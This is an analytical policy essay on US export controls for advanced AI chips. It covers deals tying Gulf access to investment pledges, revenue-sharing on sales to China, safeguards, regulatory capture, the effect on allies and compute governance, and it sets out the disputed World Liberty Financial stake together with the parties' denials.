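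American companies also invest in the UAE. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported that Microsoft plans to invest $15.2 billion in technology there. Any estimate of what the United States gains from Emirati capital should subtract what American companies spend in the Gulf as a result of the same partnership.

ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* opposes the deal but concedes that it might make sense if nobody else could deploy capital and electricity the way the Gulf states can, and nothing could change that. McGurk's argument depends on a similar assumption, which is more plausible for electricity than for capital. Cheap electricity in Abu Dhabi is a reason to build there.

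### Whether the buyer can pay

The Associated Press called the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge "outsized" for a country with an annual GDP of roughly $540 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the pledge would equal about a quarter of GDP each year.

Defenders can reasonably reply that state investment funds pay out of wealth built up over decades, while GDP measures only one year's output. The two governments say Emirati investments in the United States are already worth more than $1 trillion. If $1 trillion earns 5 percent a year and its owners reinvest the earnings, it grows by about $630 billion in a decade, leaving about $77 billion a year to come from new money. At 9 percent, it grows by almost $1.4 trillion with no new money from Abu Dhabi.

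The UAE may well be able to keep its investment promise if reinvested earnings count toward it. But the more easily it can do so by leaving its money where it is, the less the United States has gained from the promise.

The part of the pledge that depends on chips is much easier to afford. In the earlier example, Emirati investors would need $20 billion a year for the match, or about $24 billion (4 percent of GDP) if G42 also buys its fifth of the chips. That example assumed $40,000 per chip, but the real price may be higher. The Commerce Department values the Qatar deal at "tens of billions of dollars", which for 300,000 chips means at least $67,000 each, perhaps because that figure includes the servers around them. At that price the UAE would need about $40 billion a year, or 7 percent of GDP, which would be a heavy burden but possible for a state with large funds.

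It is harder to know what officials will count as investment. The White House's list of more than $200 billion in deals from the May 2025 visit includes a $4 billion aluminum smelter in Oklahoma, which is clearly an Emirati investment in American industry. But the list also includes a $14.5 billion order for Boeing aircraft, which is a purchase, and $60 billion of oil and gas production with Abu Dhabi's national oil company. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that such headline figures are "often flimsier than they appear" and often include projects already underway.

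The case for linkage is stronger if it rests on matching chip shipments to investment rather than on the $1.4 trillion pledge. Officials can compare a finished data center in Ohio with a shipment to Abu Dhabi, and they can release the chips in batches as construction progresses. The United States reportedly did something like this in October 2025.

### Drawing buyers away from China

Supporters also argue that a country whose data centers run on American chips and software will find it costly to switch to China's. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told a Washington conference in March 2026 that the sales to the UAE had been a turning point (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). The Abu Dhabi campus is meant to serve customers across the developing world. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, quoted by the UAE Embassy, expects Gulf data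 centers aligned with American firms to operate on a larger scale than China's efforts in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

Ambassador Al Otaiba promises that the UAE will not try to align with both the United States and China: "We are not hedging." The best evidence for his claim is G42's conduct. According to Chavez, the company removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, and began checking its business partners against American sanctions and export lists. It also committed to moving important parts of its computing to Microsoft's cloud.

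These steps support the view that access to American technology can pull a company away from China, but they offer much less support for the view that investment pledges can. G42 took them around the time of its April 2024 agreement with Microsoft, a year before the matching commitment. Under that agreement, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and what G42 offered in return was distance from China.

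The Emirati state moved more slowly than the company. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted in May 2025 that both the UAE and Saudi Arabia had held joint military exercises with China within the previous two years. Since then the UAE has signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains. In November 2026 it joined Qatar, Israel and others in a further accord on protecting those supply chains, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). The accord sets out a "common understanding" and proposes five working groups, so it is better evidence of which side the signatories want to be on than of what they will give up.

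The war with Iran makes the effect of the chips even harder to isolate. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) linked the July rule to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. A Gulf state that depends on American military help has reasons to stay close to the United States whatever chips it uses.

### A stated price

Chavez reports that some close partners of the United States complained that nobody had explained whether the diffusion rule limited their access because of their politics, a technical risk, or the way they might use the chips. When a refusal is unexplained, governments and the public can do little except guess or lobby. If a government knows what investment is required for access, it can decide whether to make it, and the public can judge whether the requirement is sensible.

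This is a good argument for a published ratio of investment to chips, but the Gulf deals don't have one. Even the withdrawn draft rule, which came closest to setting one, reportedly gave no figure. The Qatar announcement gives the number of chips but not what Qatar owes. New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank that supports the UAE investment framework, complained in January of a "lack of long-term certainty" over chip supply, investment in American data centers and the rules against diversion.

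Oddly, the clearest terms apply to sales to China. In January 2026, BIS listed what exporters of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips must certify about the product, the business, the users and the effect on the American market (Mayer Brown, 2026). The next day the president announced a 25 percent tariff that covers such chips. BIS still decides case by case, but exporters can read the conditions and work out the cost.

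Chavez wants more than clarity. In an endnote to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, he criticized an earlier arrangement under which chip makers would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China. He wrote that such "pay-to-export" models dilute American leverage and make it normal to transfer advanced technology with little oversight. He would also publish criteria for access, but his are a country's strategic alignment, the strength of its institutions, the intended use and the size of the project, not investment in the United States.

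### Bargains in trade, aid and arms

Governments have long attached economic terms to things other countries want from them. They trade one tariff cut for another, and donors often require recipients to spend aid on the donor's goods. Arms deals commonly include offsets, in which the seller invests in the buyer's country. A government that controls a scarce technology and asks for nothing in return would be unusual by this standard.

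The comparison with trade is partly right. A government can legitimately seek economic benefits for its citizens, and the other side is free to decline. But a country can bargain away a tariff without making anyone less safe, whereas export controls exist because some exports are dangerous. An investment such as a data center in Ohio doesn't make a dangerous shipment safer, and it is hard to see why an ally should have to invest to get permission for a safe one.

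I think the best argument for tying chip access to investment is that most shipments fall between harmless and too dangerous to allow. They carry some risk, which officials may reasonably accept when the benefits are large enough, as they do when they approve arms sales. More compute at home is one such benefit, and arguably a security benefit too. This works if officials first decide which risks are too great to accept for any amount of investment, and consider the investment only afterward.

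Aid and arms sales are weaker precedents. An aid donor gives money away and gets part of it back in orders, while the Gulf buyer pays full price for its chips and then invests as well. Arms offsets direct money into the buyer's economy, whereas matching investment directs it into the seller's. Countries buying fighter jets can also usually play several sellers against each other, which buyers of the best AI chips mostly can't do. Both arrangements show that governments use their bargaining power, but that doesn't by itself justify the practice.

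The UAE Embassy offers a closer parallel in the 2009 agreement under which the United States cooperates with the UAE on civilian nuclear energy. The UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, and people have since called the agreement the "gold standard," a phrase Al Otaiba borrowed for the AI partnership. In both cases the UAE accepted conditions to get a sensitive American technology. But the nuclear conditions dealt directly with the technology's danger, because enrichment and reprocessing can lead to a bomb. The agreement is therefore a poor precedent for investment pledges, though an excellent one for security conditions. Congress also had a chance to review the nuclear agreement, as the law requires, while the AI framework needed no such review.

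### Safeguards

Defenders cite safeguards to answer a different objection, that the chips are too risky to export at all. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the agreement with the UAE has "strong security guarantees", according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*. The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that Sacks called the arrangement "trust-but-verify" and said an inspector could go to a data center and count the racks. He thought people had greatly exaggerated the danger of smuggling.

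Large-scale physical theft would be hard to hide. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 large cabinets, and an inspector would notice if many went missing. But counting chips doesn't show who is using them over the internet. The UAE Embassy points to a system G42 is testing to address this, which uses cryptography to track the chips' work and lets American partners check in real time that only authorized customers have access. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system but described it as voluntary, so G42 could drop it unless BIS makes it a condition of access.

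The second safeguard is to have American companies run most of the data centers. American companies would reportedly receive four-fifths of the UAE's chips. The Qatar deal reserves two-thirds of the chips for data centers they operate, and the other 100,000 go to the state AI company QAI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agree that officials can worry less when an American company is accountable for the chips, but add that these companies can see only part of what their customers do.

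Microsoft's arrangement in the UAE is the most developed. The company told the Associated Press that it had received licenses in September 2025 to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips under "stringent" safeguards. According to Chavez, Microsoft operates its own section within G42's data centers, and its agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. But neither company has released the text, and the agreement seems to cover only the systems Microsoft runs. When Chavez wrote in October 2025, the much larger Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi had no equivalent.

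The Qatar deal includes rules on physical and remote access and requires checks on who the customers are. BIS promises to monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", and it already keeps an export control officer in the UAE, as it noted in the Federal Register. These are the right things to check, but checking them will take a lot of staff, and the GAO found that the licensing side of BIS had barely grown.

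## The case that such bargains weaken control over AI chips

The main objection to linkage concerns how officials decide to allow an export, so better inspections would not answer it. Companies used to be unable to pay for an exemption from an export control, however much they stood to lose in sales. That changed with Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had sold widely in China. The Trump administration banned those sales in 2025, agreed in July to allow them again as part of talks over Chinese rare earths, and in August asked for a share of the revenue, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump's unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks* (2025). Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China.

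Trump said publicly that he had told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, "I want you to pay us as a country something", and had started the bargaining at 20 percent. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reported that some of BIS's career staff, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news.

Both leaders of the House Select Committee on China objected to the deal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, did not want a precedent giving the government a reason to license sales that improve China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said the deal signaled to China and American allies that US security principles "are negotiable for the right fee". Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, called the deal "a sort of quid pro quo that doesn't belong in national security". Jake Sullivan,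 Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation".

The criticism continued in December, when the administration offered China more powerful chips for a 25 percent share. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, called this a "pay-to-play scheme". Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, told Congress that executives seemed to have reshaped policy for short-term profit, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

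These critics were all discussing sales to China. Fewer people have objected to investment from friendly countries as such, though Saif Khan came close when he complained that the draft rule of early 2026 looked like leverage over allies. Some of the harms critics predict would follow from any sale of access, while others depend on the buyer being a rival.

### When money competes with security

A licensing official normally asks who will use the chips and whether they might be diverted to more dangerous users. An offer of investment adds a second consideration that is hard to weigh against the first. The security risk is an estimate of what a buyer may do in three years, often based on classified intelligence, whereas the investment is a figure that a cabinet secretary can announce next week.

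An offer should make no difference in a clear case, since presumably no offer would get chips to North Korea. But in a borderline case, an official who recommends denial has to defend giving up a definite benefit to avoid a possible harm. Buyers will notice this and may work on a bigger offer instead of better safeguards.

Research on driver's licenses shows how payments can undermine a licensing test. In *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2007) randomly offered some applicants a bonus for getting a license quickly and others free driving lessons. Both groups obtained more licenses than a comparison group. But applicants offered the bonus were more likely to make extra payments, through private agents, and to get a license without knowing how to drive. The payments therefore changed who got licenses, as well as moving money from applicants to agents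 and officials.

The Indian payments were illicit, so the experiment is a better model for deals made for private benefit than for public payments to the Treasury. For public payments, it supports only the narrower point that a test becomes less effective once applicants have another way to pass it.

The administration has replied that the sales would do little harm to security. It said that China already had plenty of H20s, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best chip". On this view, officials settled the security question first and asked for money afterward. The timing is partly consistent with this, since the government announced the approvals a month before the payment. But the approvals were themselves part of a trade bargain, and the same administration had banned the chip only months earlier. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies also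 disputed that the chip was harmless. He said in Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025) that a supercomputer needs only 2,700 H20s.

Defenders have better evidence from 2026. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that when Democrats attacked the January rule on H200 sales, the Republican congressman Brian Mast replied that it excludes military users and restricts remote access. In March, Alper and Nellis wrote that security requirements were delaying the shipments and might lead China not to buy at all. If the government had wanted only its 25 percent, it would have dropped those requirements.

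The remote-access rule of November 2026 also tightened controls, so officials evidently still make some decisions for security reasons. But the rule leaves the commerce secretary "wide discretion" over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*). An offer of investment can matter most where officials have discretion.

### Rich buyers and safe buyers

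Kendler also warned that the process "may not be equitable for all companies". Suppose, for example, that two buyers each want 10,000 chips at $40,000 apiece. Under the dollar-for-dollar match described earlier, each must also invest $400 million in the United States. One buyer is a Gulf fund that could earn 10 percent elsewhere but gets 8 percent from its American project. It gives up $8 million a year, or $800 per chip.

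The other buyer is a company in a poorer country with reliable export controls and no ties to China's military. It has to borrow at 12 percent to make the same investment, so it loses $16 million a year, or $1,600 per chip. The match costs the poorer buyer twice as much, for reasons unrelated to which buyer is more likely to lose control of the chips. The company may also not find a lender for the $800 million it needs to cover both the chips and the match.

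The draft rule of early 2026 addressed this problem well for small buyers. It would have applied the investment condition only to installations of more than 200,000 chips, so both buyers in the example would have faced only security checks. But a group of poorer countries that wanted to share one large data center would still have faced the problem.

Wealth already decides who gets most expensive things, as defenders can also point out, but export controls are supposed to be an exception. The UAE has promised a great deal of money and now has better access to chips than many countries with longer records in export control. BIS also gave other reasons for this, so the case is consistent with the critics' argument but doesn't prove it.

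### Income the government comes to count on

A government that takes a share of chip sales loses money whenever it denies a license. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Export Compliance Daily that this "creates perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to approve harmful exports. The effect would grow over time. Within a few years, budget officials would include the money in their forecasts, and anyone who wanted to tighten the controls would have to say what would replace it. Gresser (2025), of the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, concludes that the government shouldn't earn money from approving sales.

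The government's financial incentive to approve exports is probably small, because the sums are small relative to its budget. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of chips to China in a year, a 25 percent share would bring in $2.5 billion, or about 0.05 percent of the roughly $5 trillion the federal government collects annually. The incentive also depends on where the money goes. BIS would have a strong reason to approve exports if it kept the payments, and a much weaker one if they went into the general budget.

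A charge also discourages some sales. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected the 15 percent payment to cut the chip makers' gross margins on those chips by five to 15 percentage points. If the charge were high enough, companies might not export. Harrell's argument is therefore strongest for a charge low enough to keep sales going but high enough that some official would not want to lose the revenue.

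Investment creates a different kind of dependence because its benefits are concentrated in particular places. Losing a $4 billion data center would barely affect the US economy, but it would matter a great deal to the Ohio county where the building stands half-finished.

### Punishing an investor

That kind of dependence matters most when a buyer breaks the rules. Suppose inspectors discover that a Gulf data center has been renting thousands of chips to a Chinese military laboratory. The obvious penalty is to stop further shipments, but a fund with the same owner is halfway through paying for the data center in Ohio and could stop paying. The state's governor, the builders and the cloud company that planned to use the site would then have a reason to ask Washington for leniency. The buyer can foresee this, so the threat of a penalty deters it less.

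A strong reply from defenders is that the investment also gives the United States leverage over the investor. A building in Ohio can't be moved abroad, and American courts and officials have authority over it. An investor with billions of dollars in the United States has more to lose from a scandal than a buyer with no investment there.

An investment pledge gives both sides leverage, which shifts from the buyer to the United States as the money is spent. If the UAE spreads its pledge evenly over ten years, most of the money will remain unspent for the first five. So far, though, no public case shows the United States treating a Gulf buyer leniently because of its investments.

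A related problem is who supplies the information. In March 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to pause licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast Asia. They cited an indictment involving the server maker Super Micro Computer. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026), they wrote that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome". Linkage gives the government a stake in the outcome as well. (The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, raises the separate question of whether a chip maker's influence has slowed enforcement.)

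Private oversight has the same weakness. Under their 2024 agreement, Microsoft and G42 set up a joint committee that is supposed to meet quarterly to review compliance, according to Chavez. Its members probably know more about the data centers than any government inspector could, but they represent two companies that both want the partnership to continue.

### Capture

George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, offered a theory of why regulators end up serving the companies they regulate. He treated regulation as something politicians supply and industries demand. A small group of companies with a lot at stake will organize, lobby and pay for what it wants. The public has more at stake in total, but each person's share is too small for most to act. Regulation therefore tends to favor the industry, even if nobody breaks the law.

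Chip licenses fit Stigler's theory well. One approval can be worth billions of dollars to a company, while the danger is spread over everyone and may never materialize. Stigler also expected established companies to seek rules that keep out competitors. The November 2026 rule has that effect in Malaysia, where American cloud companies can get chips without the license that their local rivals need. But the rule could also have been written this way because the United States can hold an American company to account more easily than a foreign one.

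Technology companies have more reason to fight export controls than they did during the Cold War, according to Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*. In 1960 the US government paid for 65 percent of the country's research and development, and for four years the Defense Department and NASA were the only buyers of semiconductors. Companies had little reason to anger their best customer over sales to the Soviet Union. By 2024 the government's share of research spending had fallen to 19 percent, and federal purchases make up less than 1 percent of sales at companies such as Micron and Qualcomm. China accounted for more than a fifth of Nvidia's sales in 2022. Export controls now work like a tax on the companies that the United States relies on for its technological lead, and those companies fight them.

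Bloomfield and Gordon describe a policy that swings between strict and lax. This is not quite regulatory capture, because an industry that controlled its regulator would not have faced the H20 ban or the November rule. Linking chip access to investment or political favor could make the swings worse by giving companies and buyers a respectable way to bargain for a lax period.

Bloomfield and Gordon propose nearly the opposite of a revenue share. They would make controls stricter and give the affected companies tax credits for research, so that the government pays companies to accept controls instead of charging them for relief. They concede that this looks like a handout to some of the world's richest companies. It would at least remove some of the companies' reasons to lobby, which the 15 percent payment did not do, because Nvidia still keeps 85 cents of every dollar it earns from an approval.

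### What allies conclude

The United States can't control advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML makes the most sophisticated machines for printing them, and Japanese and South Korean firms supply other tools and parts (Fortune, 2025). Washington has spent years asking these countries to limit their business with China.

Such a request costs an ally money. China accounted for 19 percent of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, down from 36 percent in the previous quarter, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). The Dutch government can defend lost sales to voters if the danger is real and the Americans are making sacrifices too, but this becomes harder if Washington sells its own controlled chips when offered enough in return. Kaushik expects allies to suspect that Washington will sell to China itself as soon as that brings "a better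 trade deal".

Allied governments have complained in public, but mostly about issues other than the sale of export licenses. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to oppose the MATCH Act, a bill that would push allies to adopt stricter American controls on chipmaking equipment. He told reporters that "cooperation by force" was undesirable (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). This objection to coercion would apply even if the United States had never sold a license.

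Allies have other reasons for mistrust. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* mentions tariffs, threats to invade a NATO member, and the departure of BIS experts who used to negotiate with allied governments. It would be very hard to separate the effect of these from the effect of bargaining over chip access.

Defenders can also point out that allies are joining Pax Silica. On the same trip, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration that made the Netherlands a member, and Japan and South Korea have also joined. The Trump administration was also not the first to bargain with chips. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that governments historically adjusted controls only in response to threats, technology or an adversary's behavior, but that this began to change in the Biden years. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*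 (2025), one of the three aims of Biden's diffusion rule was to gain leverage for deals with individual countries.

But an ally can stay in the group while preparing to depend on it less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It advises middle powers to be careful about depending on AI systems they do not control and to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded countries. If they follow that advice, the United States will have less to bargain with later, whatever it asks for.

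### The gatekeeper in proposals to govern compute

Many proposals for making AI safer use chips as a point of control, an approach called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the best-known account, argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because authorities can detect large clusters, restrict access to the hardware and measure how much of it people have, and because only a few companies can make it. Besides these features of chips and their makers, the approach needs a gatekeeper who bases decisions about access on risk.

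Linkage threatens that assumption for the largest clusters, which are the main concern of compute governance because they can train the most capable models. The buyers who can afford those clusters also have the most money to offer. Under the draft rule as Reuters described it, though not as Bloomberg did, the biggest buyers could have invested instead of giving security guarantees.

Sastry and colleagues take the abuse of power seriously, warning that compute governance can "prop up the powerful" and that a reserve of chips, which officials would release to slow or speed up AI, might give individual policymakers too much power. But their chapter on risks has only one sentence on regulatory capture, about how powerful actors, including corporations, may try to use the state for their own ends. Earlier they define policymakers as "(ideally legitimate)" authorities, but they say little more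 about legitimacy.

They come closest to the problem in a passage about cloud companies. They want regulators rather than the companies to set the rules for which customers may use large amounts of compute, because the companies have a profit incentive to approve too many. A government that takes 25 percent of the revenue has the same incentive, though a weaker one, so giving it the decision solves less of the problem than it appears to.

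Their proposed safeguards include public comment on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general, judicial review and public reports. These would help; the UAE rule of July 2026, for example, took effect without public comment. The list omits limits on officials' own investments, a duty for applicants to disclose what they have given or promised, and a ban on charging for approval. An inspector general might catch an official who takes a bribe, but has little to uncover when the president has already announced the price of approval at a press conference.

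In fairness, Sastry and colleagues were writing in February 2024, when paying for an export license was almost unheard of. Some later work also concentrates on other problems:

- *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls access to chips a key lever, and its research questions about compute include where the chips are and how many could escape monitoring.
- *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes controls built into chips, because they would create a security hole or let the government watch what people compute.
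- *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) asks who sets the rules, but treats the hard part as persuading manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC to take part.

The omission will matter more if controls become more technical. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working, or slow down, unless a regulator periodically renewed their authorization. This would solve the problem that officials have little control over today's chips after delivery. It would also let a government that trades access for investment or political favor demand more at every renewal.

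They also suggest, speculatively, that a very large training run could require approval from several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body. This might help because a buyer would have to win over all of them. But they note that every party with a veto can also block useful work.

An elected government that controls access to ordinary goods is entitled to weigh jobs and investment as well as risk. A defender of these bargains could argue that the same holds for AI chips, since no one who controls access to a good decides on risk alone. But proposals to govern compute usually rest on the possibility of catastrophe, which a promise of jobs does nothing to reduce.

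### The narrower objection

Someone can reject most of these arguments and still object to how the United States has made its bargains. On this view, a government may ask for a data center in Ohio just as it may ask for a lower tariff, but it should finish the security review before it discusses money, publish the terms, and ensure that nobody who takes part in the decision profits from it.

Some Democrats took roughly this position on the 15 percent deal. According to NOTUS's *Critics of Trump’s Chip Deal Say It’s Undercutting His Efforts*, they agreed with its spirit but wanted Congress to play an active part in approving export licenses. Jeannette Chu, a former senior policy adviser at BIS, asked how the administration would ensure that officials still judged applications "on the basis of facts and merit", but she didn't say they had stopped doing so.

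Chavez applies the same standard to the Gulf. He thinks the partnerships there could become models for others if they include transparency and effective oversight. Without these, he warns, they could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". When he wrote in October 2025, neither Amazon nor Nvidia had announced a security agreement with Saudi Arabia's Humain like the one between Microsoft and G42.

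Governments have some good reasons for secrecy. License files contain trade secrets, and if a negotiator reveals the terms given to one country, the next will ask for the same. These reasons justify protecting details and delaying disclosure until a deal is done, but they don't justify withholding the ratio of investment to chips, or the targets that the UAE has supposedly exceeded, for years afterward.

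If the United States published a price for access, Congress could debate it and buyers could plan around it. But the government would still find it awkward to punish a large investor, and the Dutch would still wonder why ASML should give up sales that Nvidia can pay to make.

Granting access to chips in return for private benefit is harder to defend than attaching any public condition, but it is also harder to prove. The main dispute is whether an Emirati-backed stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, had anything to do with the UAE's access to chips.

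## Whether private money influenced the UAE's access to chips

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that members of the Trump and Witkoff families launched in 2024. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, his son Eric reportedly signed a contract to sell 49 percent of the company to a firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, who chairs G42 and MGX. Steve Witkoff, whose sons helped found the company, became Trump's special envoy to the Middle East. The Wall Street Journal first reported the sale a year later, after the United States had agreed to supply the UAE with advanced chips.

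Official texts or the parties' own statements document most of the main events, but some important details rest on press reports. The claim that the money influenced the chip decisions is an allegation.

| Date | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | Sale of 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million | Sale documented; date, share, price and buyer reported |
| Early 2025 | First payment of $250 million, mostly to Trump and Witkoff family entities | Reported |
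| Early May 2025 | MGX says it will pay for a $2 billion stake in Binance with World Liberty's stablecoin | Documented |
| Mid-May 2025 | The United States and the UAE announce their chip partnership | Documented; 500,000 chips a year reported |
| November 19, 2025 | Commerce authorizes up to 35,000 chips for G42 and the same for Saudi Arabia's Humain | Documented |
| July 10, 2026 | BIS lets G42 buy chips without licenses and promises MGX favorable review | Documented |
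| 2025 and 2026 | The private deals influenced the decisions on chips | Alleged by Democrats; denied by World Liberty and the White House |

### The stake in World Liberty

A company spokesperson confirmed the sale, according to Weiss's Fortune article *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto* (2026). The details come from company documents that The Wall Street Journal reviewed. According to Bloomberg News' summary, *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), the buyer first paid $250 million. Of that, $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the Witkoff family.

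The $187 million may be a calculation rather than a recorded payment. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026), from ABC News, gave it as the most the family could have received, based on who owned the company at the time. The figure is almost exactly 75 percent of $250 million.

Senator Elizabeth Warren later gave a larger figure, saying in a July 2026 statement that newly revealed information showed Trump made $263 million from the deal (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The two figures are compatible if the buyer has paid the full $500 million. The family's 75 percent would then be $375 million, and Trump reportedly owns 70 percent of one of the family entities, which would make his share $262.5 million. This is only an inference, but it suggests that the second half of the money arrived while Trump was president.

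The buyer was Aryam Investment 1, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Some accounts name G42 as the buyer instead, which would mean that a company seeking American chips had itself paid the president's family. Most describe Aryam as a separate firm tied to Tahnoon, but Weiss reported that the two men who signed for the buyer hold top positions at G42. In a February letter, House Oversight Democrats (2026) and other members of Congress wrote that G42's chief executive and general counsel had received two of the five seats on World Liberty's board. Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach held two of the others.

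The price of $500 million for 49 percent valued World Liberty at about $1 billion. The company was then a few months old, and its only product was a cryptocurrency. An investor could still have expected to profit. ABC News reported that the Trump family gained roughly $5 billion on paper when the cryptocurrency began trading. But much of World Liberty's appeal came from the president's name, so it is hard to tell whether the buyer was betting on the business or on the family.

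### The Binance transaction

The second deal involved USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty launched in March 2025. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency meant to keep a constant value, in this case one dollar. In May, Zach Witkoff announced in Dubai that MGX would use USD1 to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Decoder's *UAE poured billions into Trump-linked crypto firm as U.S. weighed chip deal*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this as an investment in World Liberty, but the investment was in Binance and World Liberty supplied the means of payment.

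World Liberty still stood to gain, because MGX had to deposit $2 billion with it to get the coins. World Liberty puts such deposits into short-term US government debt and keeps the interest. At the yield of 3.5 to 4.1 percent reported by DL News, the deposit would earn $70 million to $82 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation. World Liberty would have to return the $2 billion principal to anyone who cashed in the coins.

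MGX could have paid in dollars or in a more established stablecoin. Its reasons for choosing a two-month-old coin are not public. The choice gave World Liberty income and a prominent customer about two weeks before the two governments announced the chip partnership. The Decoder wrote that the two deals "advanced in parallel", but the timing alone does not show whether they were part of a single bargain.

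### The sentence about MGX

The July 2026 rule gave the UAE far better terms. In its explanation of the rule in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review export license applications involving the UAE-headquartered company MGX" for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. BIS gave no reason for naming MGX and made no such promise to any other company in the rule.

The promise is weaker than what G42 received, because MGX still needs licenses and the promise is not part of the binding regulation. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also object to an MGX application even if BIS wants to approve it. But BIS officials now know before they read an application from MGX that the bureau wants to approve it.

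According to the February letter from House Democrats, G42 is a part owner of MGX, and the G42 executives on World Liberty's board also sit on MGX's. If so, BIS promised favorable treatment to MGX, which has directors who sit on World Liberty's board with the president's son. An innocent explanation is that MGX is a large investor in American AI, including OpenAI's Stargate project, and the administration openly rewards such investors. BIS could have given this explanation in the rule but didn't.

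Warren objected to the promise on August 5, the day BIS published it. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, she called the rule's timing "alarming" in light of the World Liberty stake. But her seven questions were about security and how officials had reviewed the change. None mentioned MGX or World Liberty, so even complete answers might not have explained where the promise came from.

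### The denials

World Liberty's spokesperson, David Wachsman, told ABC News that "neither President Trump nor Steve Witkoff had any involvement whatsoever in this transaction". He called any claim of a connection to the administration's actions on chips "100% false". He said the company made the deal because it believed this was best for its growth, and that it was "ridiculous and un-American" to hold a private American company raising capital to a standard no similar company has to meet. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*, he added that World Liberty neither wants nor receives special treatment, and that Trump and Witkoff have had no part in the company since taking office.

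The White House denied any connection between the investment and the chip approvals. Its spokesperson Anna Kelly said that Trump "only acts in the best interests of the American public", that his children manage the trust holding his assets, and that "there are no conflicts of interest." David Warrington, then White House counsel, said that Trump takes no part in business deals that would involve his constitutional role, and that he performs his duties ethically. Warrington called any suggestion to the contrary "either ill-informed or malicious".

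Warrington also said that Witkoff follows the ethics rules and takes no part in official matters that could affect his finances. A person close to Witkoff told the Inquirer that Witkoff, as Middle East envoy, was briefed on the G42 negotiations but not involved in them. DL News, by contrast, wrote that he had helped strike the chip deal.

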